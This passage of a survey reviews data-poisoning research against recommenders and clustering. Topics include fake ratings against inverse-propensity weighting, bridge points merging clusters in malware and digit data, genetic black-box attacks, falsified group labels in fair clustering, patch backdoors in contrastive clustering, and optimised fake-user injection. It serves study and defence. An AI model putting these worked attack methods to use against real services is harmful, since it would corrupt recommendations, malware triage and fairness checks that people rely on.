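Other methods avoid propensities. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) divides current work into methods that reweight the data and methods that start from a diagram of what causes what. DICE, one of the diagram-based methods, tries to separate a user's interest in an item from the tendency to follow the crowd. According to Chen and Dong (2020) in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, the drawback of causal diagrams is that they need assumptions about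 how the data arose, and the drawbacks of weighting are high variance and the need for correct propensities. *How Graph Convolutions Amplify Popularity Bias for Recommendation?* (2023) criticises a method that combines weighting with filled-in ratings, because it helps rarely chosen items but greatly reduces accuracy.

### What one fake rating is worth

Weighting gives the most influence to the records least likely to appear, and an attacker can supply such records on purpose. In the example above, suppose the operator has estimated a propensity for each song, and a false five-star rating appears for a song with a propensity of 0.05. That rating counts twenty times, which adds 5/0.05, or 100, to the sum and raises the estimated average from 2.6 to 3.6.

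The size of the effect depends on which version of the method is used. Schnabel and colleagues also describe a self-normalised estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of songs. The table compares the possibilities.

| Method | Without the fake | With the fake | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 4.14 | 4.20 | 0.06 |
| IPS, propensity set by song | 2.60 | 3.60 | 1.00 |
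| Self-normalised, propensity set by song | 2.60 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| Self-normalised, propensities clipped at 0.1 | 3.00 | 3.29 | 0.29 |
| IPS, propensity set by rating value | 2.60 | 2.70 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the operator gives the fake five the same propensity as any other five, 0.5, so it counts only twice. A fake rating of two would count twenty times and raise the estimate to 3.00. Any added rating raises the estimate because this version divides by the fixed number of songs. If the operator divided by the sum of the weights instead, the same fake two would lower the estimate to 2.50.

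After one fake, even the most exposed version gives 3.60, which is closer to the true 2.6 than the ordinary average is. After a second fake, it gives 4.60, and the ordinary average is closer at 4.25.

If the propensity depends only on the song, all of a song's ratings, real and fake, have the same weight. Its weighted average then equals its unweighted average, so the weights don't make that average easier to take over. The fake ratings do gain influence over whatever the model fits across many songs, such as the overall average or the vectors that describe users.

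The argument above rests on arithmetic, and published attacks on debiased recommenders are hard to find. The nearest test comes from medicine and control engineering. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked methods that use old records to estimate how well a new decision rule, such as a new way of choosing treatments, would work. Several of these methods weight each record by its probability under the new rule divided by its estimated probability under the old one. An attacker who alters the records can therefore distort the weights as well as the outcomes.

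Lobo and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker who can change a small share of the records, each by a limited amount. The attack estimates how much a slight change to each record would move the result, then alters the most influential records. Changing 3% to 5% of the recorded states produced errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of the best treatment rule for simulated HIV patients, and more than 100% in a standard control problem.

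Two of the methods that divide by the sum of the weights were relatively robust, while one that doesn't was among the least robust, which fits the difference between 3.0 and 3.6 in the table. But a third method that divides by the sum was also among the least robust. It combines weighting with a learned model of outcomes, which the attacker can also corrupt.

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) and *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (2023) study attacks on systems that learn from clicks how to order a list. These systems assume a model of how people look through the list, for instance from top to bottom until something attracts them. Wang and colleagues prove that, despite this model of honest users, an attacker can keep a target item at the top nearly all the time, with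 total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average tampering per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

### Ratings that contradict each other

Weighting corrects for bias in which ratings are recorded but assumes that each recorded rating is right. People asked to rate the same thing twice often give different ratings. In an experiment reported in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), participants rated film trailers several times. Only 35% were consistent throughout, about half used two different ratings for the same trailer, and 15% used three or more.

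Such inconsistency limits how accurate any recommender can appear to be. When people re-rated films, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their two ratings was about 0.56 to 0.82. If both ratings are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the typical error in each is that difference divided by the square root of two, or about 0.39 to 0.58. A recommender that predicted everyone's settled opinion exactly would still show an error of that size when tested on recorded ratings. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* warns that repeating the same test might even reverse the order of two recommenders, so a small difference in accuracy is weak evidence that one is better.

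Clicks and plays are even weaker evidence, as Hu and colleagues argued. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) explains that the music streaming service counts listening to a song as a positive sign and skipping it, usually within 30 seconds, as a negative one. Hu and colleagues had no such negative sign. Skips can mislead, though, because a listener may skip a favourite song that doesn't suit the moment. Music does provide repeated evidence, since people replay songs far more often than they rewatch films. During training, some recommenders discount clicks that look unreliable.

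People also click more on items near the top of a list. Search engines can correct for this by weighting each click by the inverse of its propensity, but they usually need a separate experiment, such as swapping two results, to measure the effect of position. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) avoids the experiment by learning the ranking and the propensities together from ordinary clicks, using each to help estimate the other. Fake clicks could therefore distort both the ranking and the propensities.

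### Recommenders that learn from their own effects

Most services retrain on behaviour that their earlier recommendations influenced. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this feedback loop because researchers can know what users would have liked best in a simulation, but not in a real service.

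Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders in simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. Each user chose one item per step, based on what they knew of its value to them and on its place in the recommended list. Four of the recommenders were realistic and recommended items by popularity, content, friends' choices or matrix factorisation. The fifth recommended at random, and the sixth knew every user's true preferences. The systems trained once, halfway through, in one version and retrained at every step after the first ten in the other. The results are averages over ten simulated communities.

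To measure how alike two users had become, Chaney and colleagues divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. They paired each user with the most similar other user and compared the result with that under the ideal recommender. After a single training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect faded. With repeated training, every realistic system made users more alike than their tastes justified, without serving them better. Users who got the least value from the system tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'. Matrix factorisation and the content-based system made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated their choices on fewer items.

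Some of this follows from how the simulation treats users. On average they already knew 98% of an item's value to them, so a recommender could add little to what they knew. Items also became much less attractive further down the list. For a user to choose the tenth item over the first, it had to be more than six times as valuable to them. Chaney and colleagues report that the results held when they modelled the effect of position in other ways. *T-RECS* (2021), a general tool for simulating recommenders, includes a version of the experiment that others can modify.

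Chaney and colleagues also warn that data collected under one recommender will favour similar recommenders in a test. The MovieLens ratings come from a site that uses collaborative filtering, so collaborative filtering will probably look better on them than it should. Many of the early experiments with fake profiles used MovieLens ratings. In a preliminary trial, weighting the data made simulated users less alike and served them better, though Chaney and colleagues left a full study to later work. They advise services to at least record their recommendations along with what users did.

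A feedback loop can also multiply the effect of an attack. Suppose two songs are equally good, song A has six plays and song B has four, and the service lists the more popular one first. If 80% of visitors play the first song and 20% the second, then after 100 visits A has 86 plays and B has 24. Three fake plays for B at the start reverse the order, and B ends with 87 plays against 26 for A. If the service later deletes the fakes, B still leads by 84 to 26, because real people supplied the remaining plays. The service can correct for the effect of list order only if it recorded that order. It could then divide the 80 plays by 0.8 and the 20 by 0.2, which would show that visitors liked the two songs equally.

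## Poisoning attacks on clustering, 2008–2026

In a feedback loop, a few fake plays can keep a song on top even after the service deletes them. With some clustering algorithms, a few records can do as much damage without feedback, because one well-placed record can change how hundreds of others are grouped. Such a record lies among the genuine ones, so trimming, which discards the points furthest from every centre, may not remove it.

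Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008), in *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, considered people who want to conceal their activities. They expected the records of such people to be only somewhat unusual, and so to form small clusters on the fringes of normal ones, where many mainstream algorithms can't find them. They also showed that a few carefully chosen extra records could subvert more sophisticated algorithms. Biggio and colleagues credit them with the idea of merging two clusters by adding points between them, now called bridge points.

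An algorithm that joins any two points less than 2 apart finds two clusters in six points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, with a gap of 3 between them. Adding a point at 3.5 merges the clusters, because it is only 1.5 away from both 2 and 5. An attacker can also use this rule to hide a point at the edge of a cluster. If a point at 8.5 is added to the original six instead, it joins the upper cluster, although it lies outside the range of the genuine members.

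Single-linkage hierarchical clustering with a fixed cutoff measures the distance between two clusters by their nearest members, so an attacker can merge two clusters by adding bridge points in the gap between them. Wider gaps need more points, because m evenly spaced points divide a gap g into steps of g/(m + 1), and each step has to be shorter than the cutoff. With a cutoff of 2, a gap of 9 takes four points. Across the same gap, merging two clusters of a million records each takes no more bridge points than merging two clusters of three.

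### Poisoning and obfuscation as optimisation problems

Biggio and colleagues turned these ideas into a formal attack in 2013. Let D be the genuine data, C the clustering they produce, and A′ the attacker's points, of which there can be at most m. The attacker solves

$$\max_{|A'|\le m}\ d_c\big(C,\ f_D(D\cup A')\big),\qquad d_c(Y,Y')=\lVert YY^{\top}-Y'Y'^{\top}\rVert_F$$

The function $f_D$ clusters all the points but returns the result only for the genuine ones. Y is a table with a row for each point and a column for each cluster, in which a 1 marks the cluster a point belongs to. The product $YY^{\top}$ has a 1 for every pair of points that share a cluster. The double bars with an F stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, the bridge joins nine pairs of points that were in separate clusters, and each pair appears twice in $YY^{\top}$, so the distance is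 √18, or about 4.2. The attack points must also stay within the range of the genuine data, which rules out the distant outliers that break k-means.

Biggio and colleagues use "poisoning" for an attempt to ruin the whole clustering. In what they call "obfuscation", the attacker wants to hide particular samples and tries to make the resulting clustering as close as possible to a chosen target. Each sample moves in a straight line towards the nearest member of the cluster it is meant to join, but no further than a set limit.

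No formula predicts how a hierarchical clustering will respond to a new point, so the attack adds one point at a time and picks it from a short list of candidates. Single-linkage clustering forms k clusters by leaving k − 1 links unjoined, and the candidates are the midpoints of those links. The most thorough version of the attack reruns the clustering for every candidate. Another version needs less computation because it assumes that each candidate will join the clusters on either side of it, and picks the one that would do the most damage. A variant called Bridge (Soft) instead uses estimated probabilities of cluster membership, which favours large clusters that are too far apart for a single point to join.

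### What bridge points did to malware and digits

The attacker in these experiments knew the data and the algorithm completely. The algorithm also had an unrealistic advantage. After each attack point was added, it could choose the number of clusters that best matched the clean result, but a real analyst would not have that result.

For the malware test, Biggio and colleagues drew 475 samples at a time from a collection of 1,000 and described each by six measurements of its web traffic, such as the average length of the addresses it requested. The samples formed about nine clusters. After the attacker added 25 samples, or 5% of the data, there were 20 to 25 clusters. With the Bridge (Soft) attack, the worst-hit original cluster broke into 2.8 pieces on average. Points placed at random formed their own clusters and changed nothing else.

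The result for handwritten digits was more extreme. The data were 990 images of the digits 0, 1 and 6, each treated as a point with 784 coordinates, one per pixel. Adding two images pushed the number of clusters to the permitted maximum of 100, and adding ten (1%) broke each digit into about 34 pieces. Random images again had no effect, because a random point in so many dimensions is almost certain to be far from everything else, whereas a midpoint between two real images is easy to calculate in any number of dimensions.

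Bridges can split clusters even though their purpose is to merge them. Suppose one group lies at 0, 1.8 and 3.6 and the other at 6.6, 8.4 and 10.2, and the attacker adds a bridge at 5.1. The bridge is 1.5 from each group, while neighbouring points within a group are 1.8 apart. Any cutoff above 1.8 now merges everything. To keep the groups apart, an algorithm needs a cutoff below 1.5, which leaves every point on its own. This fits the digit results, where hardly any fragments contained two different digits.

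In the obfuscation test, the attacker altered 100 images of the digit 3 to hide them among the 6s. After moderate changes, all of them clustered with the 6s but still looked much like 3s. Allowing larger changes made the attack less effective, as some of the 3s separated again. Biggio and colleagues explain that some half-altered images had served as bridges between the other 3s and the 6s, and stopped doing so once they moved closer to the 6s. An attacker might therefore need to alter only a few samples.

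### Malheur

A well-placed point helps an attacker only if they can build a real sample with those feature values. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) studied this problem using Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by its behavior in a monitored environment. Malheur represents each program as a vector with a 1 for each kind of event the program causes, then scales the vector to length one.

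The attacker can't average two such lists, and deleting behaviour might break the malware, but the attacker can always add behaviour. Suppose two programs each cause 20 kinds of event and have 16 in common. Their distance is 0.63, which is above the average cutoff of 0.49 in the study's main dataset, so they don't link directly. A copy of the first program that also causes the four kinds of event unique to the second is 0.42 from each, so it links them.

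The main dataset held 3,131 malware samples collected up to August 2009. Biggio and colleagues used half of them to set the cutoff and attacked the other half. The strongest attacks reduced 40 clusters to five with 2% poisoned samples and to one with 5%. They conclude that 3%, or roughly 50 samples, can completely subvert the clustering. Public malware services accept files from anyone, so an attacker could plausibly submit that many.

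The attack was weaker on 657 newer samples from five malware families of 2013, where it never merged all the clusters. Many bridges ended up too far from the points they were meant to connect, possibly because these samples had fewer kinds of event. The damage was still larger than the study suggests. It describes a final distance of 250 as 250 changed pairs, but by the formula above, that distance corresponds to 250²/2, or 31,250 pairs, which is 58% of all pairs among the 329 samples under attack.

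For the test, Biggio and colleagues turned off a step in Malheur that first condenses the data to a few representative samples. They say that attacking the tool with this step on would require a substantially different method. The 3% figure therefore applies to one configuration of Malheur and can't be generalized to malware clustering.

### Attacks with less knowledge

Both studies assumed an attacker who knows the whole dataset, the algorithm and its settings. They also targeted an unusually vulnerable algorithm, because a single pair of close neighbours is enough to join two clusters. Biggio and colleagues admitted in 2013 that methods based on averages, such as k-means, might resist poisoning better. Later researchers tried to develop attacks that needed less knowledge and to attack other algorithms.

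Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, moved one existing point instead of adding new ones, and looked for cases where this changed the grouping of untouched points, which they call spill-over samples. For example, suppose one cluster has points at 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5, and another has thirty points at 8. K-means keeps the two fives in the lower cluster because this gives a squared error of 21.3, against 21.9 if both join the upper one. If the attacker moves one of the fives to 8, the lower cluster's centre falls from 2.67 to 2.2, farther from the remaining five. The squared error is then 14.8 if that five stays in the lower cluster and 13.7 if it joins the upper one, so k-means reassigns it. No outlier test would flag the moved point, because it sits in the middle of a genuine cluster.

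Chhabra and colleagues prove that such cases can exist for k-means. Their attack picks the point in one cluster that is nearest to the other cluster's centre, then tries changes to it, rerunning the clustering each time to check the output. They limit the change to each measurement so that the point does not become an outlier.

The attack moved more points under Ward's method than under k-means. Ward's method is a form of hierarchical clustering that repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the squared error. Altering one image of a 4 caused it to misplace 24 of 181 images in one set of digits and 11 of 192 in another. With k-means, altering one record misplaced two of 79 wheat grains and five of 209 hand postures, counting the altered record. The datasets differ, so this is only weak evidence that k-means is more robust.

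Chhabra and colleagues describe the attack as black-box. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm is running, but does need the full dataset, an approximate version of the distance measure and a way to observe the clusters. Someone who submits malware to an antivirus company would seldom have all three.

Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, removed the restriction to two neatly separable clusters and let the attacker alter many points. Their method is a genetic algorithm, which improves a solution by random variation and selection:

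1. Start with a random set of small changes to the chosen points.
2. Submit the altered data to the clustering service and score the result by how little it resembles the original clustering, with a penalty for large or numerous changes.
3. Pick an earlier set of changes, favouring those with good scores, and swap some of its entries into the latest one.
4. Add random noise to a few entries and set a few others to zero.
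5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the best set found.

To speed up the genetic search, Cinà and colleagues pushed every change towards the target cluster's centre and stopped after 110 queries. They also prove that the search will almost surely find the best possible attack if it runs forever, but this gives little indication of what 110 queries can achieve. When they repeated one of Chhabra's tests on Ward's method, using digits 2 and 3 and altering a single image, the genetic search changed about 30 pixels and misplaced 12 images, while the older attack changed 413 pixels and misplaced two.

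In one experiment they also dropped the assumption that the attacker has the operator's data. They prepared the poisoned images on one random sample of clothing photographs and tested them on another from the same source, and the clustering still got worse. This setup is more realistic, since a real attacker can collect similar data but can't see the operator's. Some of their simulated attackers were still very powerful, though, and could alter up to 60% of the targeted cluster.

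### Speeding up attacks on density-based clustering

The genetic search reruns the clustering for every candidate, so it is slow on large datasets, especially against density-based methods such as DBSCAN and its successor HDBSCAN*. DBSCAN links points only through core points, which have at least a set number of neighbours within a set distance. If that number is ten, a single point with two neighbours cannot join two clusters, so an attacker has to add a small group of points between them.

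Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues noticed that most of the repeated work is unnecessary, and designed *Sonic*, published in full in January 2026, to avoid it. If the attacker controls 1% of the points, the distances among the other 99% never change. Sonic therefore clusters the untouched points once, using an approximate version of HDBSCAN* that can add points without starting again, and then adds only the altered points in each round.

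With 4,000 points and 110 rounds, the older search processes 440,000 points. Sonic processes about 8,400 if 40 of the points (1%) are poisoned, and about 48,000 if 400 (10%) are. By this rough count, Sonic might be 52 times faster in the first case and 9 times faster in the second. On 4,000 images of digits, Villani and colleagues measured speed-ups of 27 times at 1% and 8 to 10 times at 10%. On a set of colour photographs, they measured 84 times at 1% and 22 times at 10%. The damage to HDBSCAN* was about the same as with the older search.

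To gain speed, Sonic assumes that the attacker knows which algorithm the operator uses, an assumption that Cinà and colleagues had dropped. Villani and colleagues present the method partly as a way for operators to test their own systems, where this assumption holds.

### Which algorithms held up best

| Algorithm | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-linkage | Bridge points | Two added images among 990 produced the maximum of 100 clusters |
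| Ward's method | One moved point | Up to 24 of 181 images misplaced |
| K-means | One moved point | Up to 5 of 209 records misplaced |
| K-means++ and spectral clustering | Genetic search | Both got worse, k-means++ generally less |
| HDBSCAN* | Sonic | Got worse on all four datasets tested |

K-means++ is k-means with better-chosen starting centres. Spectral clustering first computes new coordinates for the points from a graph of their similarities. Spectral clustering did worse than k-means++ under attack, so Cinà and colleagues suggest that a transformation that improves accuracy doesn't necessarily improve robustness. The gap between the two methods widened when the data were photographs, clustered by features from a neural network. The researchers also attacked a version of k-means that runs 20 times from random starts and keeps the best result, and it failed too.

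Single-linkage clustering is clearly the most vulnerable to bridge points, and k-means performed best in these experiments, but the experiments kept attack points within a limited range. In the six-point example, the bridge at 3.5 doesn't affect k-means with two clusters. A single point at 1,000 would make k-means merge the two groups, whereas single-linkage clustering with a fixed cutoff would put that point in its own cluster and leave the other clusters unchanged. An analyst who uses k-means therefore has to remove distant points first. Running both algorithms and comparing the results might expose an attack designed for one of them, although an attacker who expects this can submit both kinds of point.

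### Making fair clustering unfair

Some organisations use clustering to sort people, such as loan applicants, and want each cluster to contain a fair mix of men and women or of ethnic groups. Fair clustering algorithms add this requirement as a constraint. They use data on each person's group to apply it, and an attacker can falsify that data without changing any other data.

Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply, and the algorithm forms two clusters with 25 of each. The attacker then changes the recorded sex of five women who resemble the people in cluster 1 and five men who resemble those in cluster 2. The algorithm again produces two clusters that each have 25 women and 25 men according to the records, but cluster 1 actually contains 30 women and 20 men, and cluster 2 contains 20 women and 30 men. If only cluster 2 gets the better loan offer, the ten false entries raise men's share of those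 offers from 50% to 60%. The operator's fairness check doesn't detect the change because it uses the falsified entries.

Chhabra, Li and colleagues tested an attack of this kind in *Robust Fair Clustering* (2023). Without knowing the algorithm, they changed the recorded group of a small share of people, and this made several leading fair clustering methods much less fair. They also proposed a more resistant method, which combines many clusterings of the data into one.

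### Clustering with learned features

K-means works poorly on raw photographs because two pictures of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. Deep clustering trains a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, treated as a point, so that images of similar subjects lie close together, and then groups the points. An attacker can therefore use poisoned data to change how the network places every point, as well as to move individual points.

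An attacker can also fool a deep clustering model after training, without interfering with the training itself. In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models* (2022), Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra trained a second network to make small changes to images, using only the outputs of the clustering model under attack. The changes misled several models and Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs of faces. This is evasion because a deep clustering model, unlike ordinary clustering, has a separate test phase in which it applies what it learned to new images. That phase also makes backdoors possible.

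Many deep clustering systems use contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The program makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to recognise that they belong together. For image i, with lists $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$ for its two versions, the loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^a,z_i^b)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^a,z_j^b)/\tau\big)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^a,z_j^a)/\tau\big)}$$

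Here sim is the cosine similarity, j runs over the images in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar images from dissimilar ones. The loss is small when the two versions of an image are much more similar to each other than to other images.

The network will use whatever makes matching easy. If an attacker pastes a small coloured patch onto an image of a dog and the patch survives the cropping, both versions contain it, and it is easier to recognise than the dog. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier attacks that exploited this in contrastive encoders, the networks that produce such lists for other programs to use. One, CorruptEncoder, planted a backdoor by poisoning a small share of the unlabelled images, and the backdoor carried over to the programs built on the encoder.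 Another, Noisy Alignment, exploits the random cropping itself. A defence called PatchSearch looks for the poisoned images and removes them before training.

### A backdoor in deep contrastive clustering

Zhou and colleagues designed their attack for clustering itself. The systems they attacked have a second loss, which trains the network to assign both versions of an image to the same cluster. Once images with the same patch have similar lists of numbers, this loss tends to keep them in the same cluster.

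In the main experiments, each class of image had its own patch, placed at random positions. With ten patches and 10% of images poisoned, each patch appears on only two or three images in a batch of 256, so it distinguishes them from nearly all the others. To trigger the backdoor, Zhou and colleagues put another class's patch on each test image. The table shows the percentage of images assigned to the right cluster, by the share of training images poisoned.

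| Dataset | Test images | None poisoned | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | Clean | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| ImageNet-10 | With patch | 89.0 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 58.4 |
| ImageNet-Dogs | Clean | 36.6 | 40.5 | 25.1 | 35.1 |
| ImageNet-Dogs | With patch | 36.5 | 16.7 | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| STL-10 | Clean | 74.8 | 78.7 | 76.5 | 74.5 |
| STL-10 | With patch | 74.5 | 9.3 | 10.4 | 8.4 |

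The patches barely affect a network that never trained on them, so the damage comes from the poisoning. An operator who tests only clean images would usually notice nothing, because performance on them mostly stays the same.

The accuracy scores of 8.4% and 9.3% on STL-10 are possible only if clusters were matched to classes beforehand on clean images, because the best matching with ten clusters always gets at least 10% right. Some of the loss may therefore come from whole classes moving together into the wrong cluster. Another measure, which ignores the names of the clusters, supports this, since at 10% poisoning it fell from 68.5 to 43.6, much less than accuracy did.

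Zhou and colleagues measure how much the grouping deteriorates, but they don't report the usual success rate, which is the share of patched images that end up in a cluster the attacker chose. The evidence that the attack disrupts clustering is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lets the attacker control the result. The attacker also needs a good deal of data, since even 5% of ImageNet-10 is 650 images. Giving each class its own patch requires knowing what the images show, although the training uses no labels. When only one class carried a patch, accuracy on patched images fell to 80.5% instead of 73.3%.

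At 10% poisoning on ImageNet-10, a patch 50 pixels wide did more harm than one of 40 or 60 pixels, perhaps because cropping destroys smaller patches and larger ones hide the subject. The attack also reduced the accuracy of three other contrastive clustering systems from about 90% to between 29% and 71%. The "hidden" in the title refers to the dormant behaviour, not to the patches, which a person could see in the training images.

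Zhou and colleagues tested one defence, knowledge distillation, in which the poisoned network learns to imitate a clean one on about 10% of the images, hand-checked to be safe. Accuracy on patched ImageNet-10 images rose from 73.3% to 85.8%, against 89.0% for a network that was never poisoned. The defence requires a clean network, and an operator who has a good one could use it instead. Distillation makes more sense when the clean network comes from a small trusted dataset and is too weak to replace the poisoned one, but the experiment doesn't isolate that case.

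## Fake users designed by optimisation, 2016–2026

The fake profiles of the 2000s followed fixed recipes, whatever algorithm the site ran. From 2016, researchers treated attacks on recommenders as optimisation problems, as Biggio and colleagues had done for clustering. They wrote programs to search for the fake ratings that would help the attacker most once a particular recommender had trained on them.

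### The two-level problem

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\min_{\hat X}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(R_{\theta^*})\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}(X,R_\theta)+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}(\hat X,\hat R_\theta)\Big]$$

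Here X is the table of real users' behaviour and $\hat X$ holds the rows the attacker adds. The symbol θ stands for everything the recommender learns, which in matrix factorisation means the user and item vectors. $R_\theta$ and $\hat R_\theta$ are its predictions for real and fake users. The inner problem is ordinary training on real and fake data together. The outer problem is to choose fake data so that the trained system does what the attacker wants. To promote item k, Tang and colleagues use

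$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}=-\sum_{u}\log\frac{\exp(r_{uk})}{\sum_i \exp(r_{ui})}$$

which is small when real users' predicted scores for item k are higher than their scores for other items.

An attacker cannot try every set of fake profiles. With 100 fake users and 300 items, each clicked or not, there are $2^{30{,}000}$ possible sets, a number with more than 9,000 digits. The attacker instead starts with some fake data and calculates the gradient, which shows, for every entry at once, whether a slightly higher value would help the attack.

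The gradient is hard to calculate because a fake rating affects real users only through training. Suppose each user and item has a single number, and the system predicts a rating by multiplying the two. A fake user whose number is 0.8 raises their rating of the target by one. In one training step of size 0.05, the target's number rises by an extra 2 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.08. The prediction goes up by 0.08 for a real user whose number is 1 and down by 0.08 for one whose number is −1. In the next step, the system uses the target's new number to update the users' numbers, which then affect other items. Calculating the exact gradient means following these effects through every step of training. Standard machine-learning software can do this by working backwards from the last step to the first.

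The attacker then adjusts the fake data slightly, retrains the model and repeats. Clicks are binary, so the attacker also has to round the adjusted values. Tang and colleagues turn values of at least 0.2 into clicks and the rest into blanks.

### Damage against looking normal

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) presented the first such attack on matrix factorisation in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*. They assume the attacker knows all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings. They defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should be secure even against someone who knows how it works, and add that an insider could reveal the details. The attacker can add a limited number of fake users, each with a limited number of ratings on the normal scale.

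Li and colleagues consider attackers who want to distort predictions in general, raise or lower the ratings of chosen items, or pursue a mixture of both goals. An attacker can also give general distortion a negative weight, and so promote one film while changing other predictions as little as possible. An operator who watches only the overall error would then see even less sign of the attack than in Lam and Riedl's experiments.

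Their first method gives each fake user a random set of items and computes the most useful ratings for them. Real users mostly rate popular films, so random choices look odd. The second method draws fake profiles at random, with probabilities that favour both normal-looking ratings and a large gain G for the attacker:

$$p(\hat X)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j}\frac{(\hat x_{ij}-\xi_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}+\beta G\Big)$$

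Real ratings for item j have average $\xi_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. β sets how much the attacker cares about the gain. With β at zero, the method comes close to the older average attack. Li and colleagues chose 0.6. At that value, raising one rating from the average to two standard deviations above it makes a profile more probable only if the gain rises by more than 3.3.

Li and colleagues tested both methods on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings by 138,000 users. The first method distorted predictions slightly more than the second, and both distorted them more than fake users who gave random ratings to random items. A paired t-test on which items the accounts had rated could distinguish the first method's profiles from real ones (p < 0.05) but not the second's (p > 0.7).

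Both comparisons are weak tests. Random ratings are a weaker baseline than the average attack, which researchers had already studied for more than a decade. The t-test checks only one property of the profiles, while detectors from the 2000s also measured how similar fake accounts were to one another.

### More recommenders and a better gradient

Other researchers soon computed attacks on other kinds of recommender. One from 2018, by Fang, Yang and colleagues and cited by Tang and colleagues, was on systems that treat users and items as a network. Such a system takes a random walk along the links from a user, occasionally returning to the start, and recommends the items it reaches most often. Suppose Alice has watched a film that three other real users and one fake account have also watched, and the fake account has watched only that film and the target film. A walk that arrives at the shared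 film moves to the fake account with probability 1/5 and from there to the target with probability 1/2, so it reaches the target one time in ten. If the fake account had watched ten films, the chance would fall to one in fifty.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) used optimisation to attack the neighbour methods that the early recipes had targeted. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) returned to matrix factorisation, in systems that show each user a short list of recommendations. It finds the real users who most influence the results for a given target by using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one record in its data changed.

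Tang and colleagues argued that these attacks were weaker than they could have been, because earlier researchers had calculated only part of the gradient. By the chain rule, the whole of it is

$$\nabla_{\hat X}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\partial\hat X}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\partial\theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\hat X}$$

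The second term is the effect through training, which they say earlier work ignored. This is a little unfair to Li and colleagues, whose calculation lets a fake rating change an item's vector. However, it treats real users' vectors as fixed, although retraining would change those too.

On an artificial dataset with 900 real users and 100 fakes, an attack that tracked the fake users' effects through all 100 training steps put the target in the top ten for 56.8% of real users. Tracking only the last five steps reduced this to 36.8%. The full calculation must store the whole model after every step, which makes it impractical for large systems.

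Tang and colleagues then attacked recommenders trained on check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, with 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. They added 131 fake users, equal to 1% of the real users. They designed these using a surrogate, a matrix factorisation model that stood in for the target recommenders, and followed the last tenth of its training. The table shows the percentage of real users who had at least one of five target venues among their 50 recommendations, before and after the attack. NCF and Mult-VAE are neural networks.

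| Popularity of the targets | Matrix factorisation | NCF | Mult-VAE | Item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of venues | 10.1 → 14.1 | 11.8 → 12.5 | 9.6 → 16.8 | 15.0 → 25.5 |
| Next 20% | 3.5 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 5.8 | 2.3 → 3.7 | 2.2 → 8.1 |
| Next 25% | 0.7 → 2.9 | 1.1 → 2.6 | 0.9 → 1.2 | 1.7 → 2.3 |
| Bottom half | 0.05 → 1.83 | 0.18 → 1.75 | 0.25 → 1.14 | 0.69 → 1.94 |

The fake users worked against systems quite unlike the surrogate, including the item-based one, and in most cases did better than fakes designed with the partial gradient. But the evidence for exact gradients is mixed. When Tang and colleagues used a neural network as the surrogate, following part of its training usually gave no better results on other systems than skipping the training term.

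For the least popular venues, the share under matrix factorisation rose 36-fold, but only from about 7 users to about 240. For the most popular, it rose by about 510 users. In Lam and Riedl's experiments, films with few ratings had been the easiest to promote, probably because the user-based algorithm ignored blanks. Matrix factorisation for clicks treats each blank as weak evidence that the user isn't interested, and an obscure venue has blanks from nearly all of the 13,100 users.

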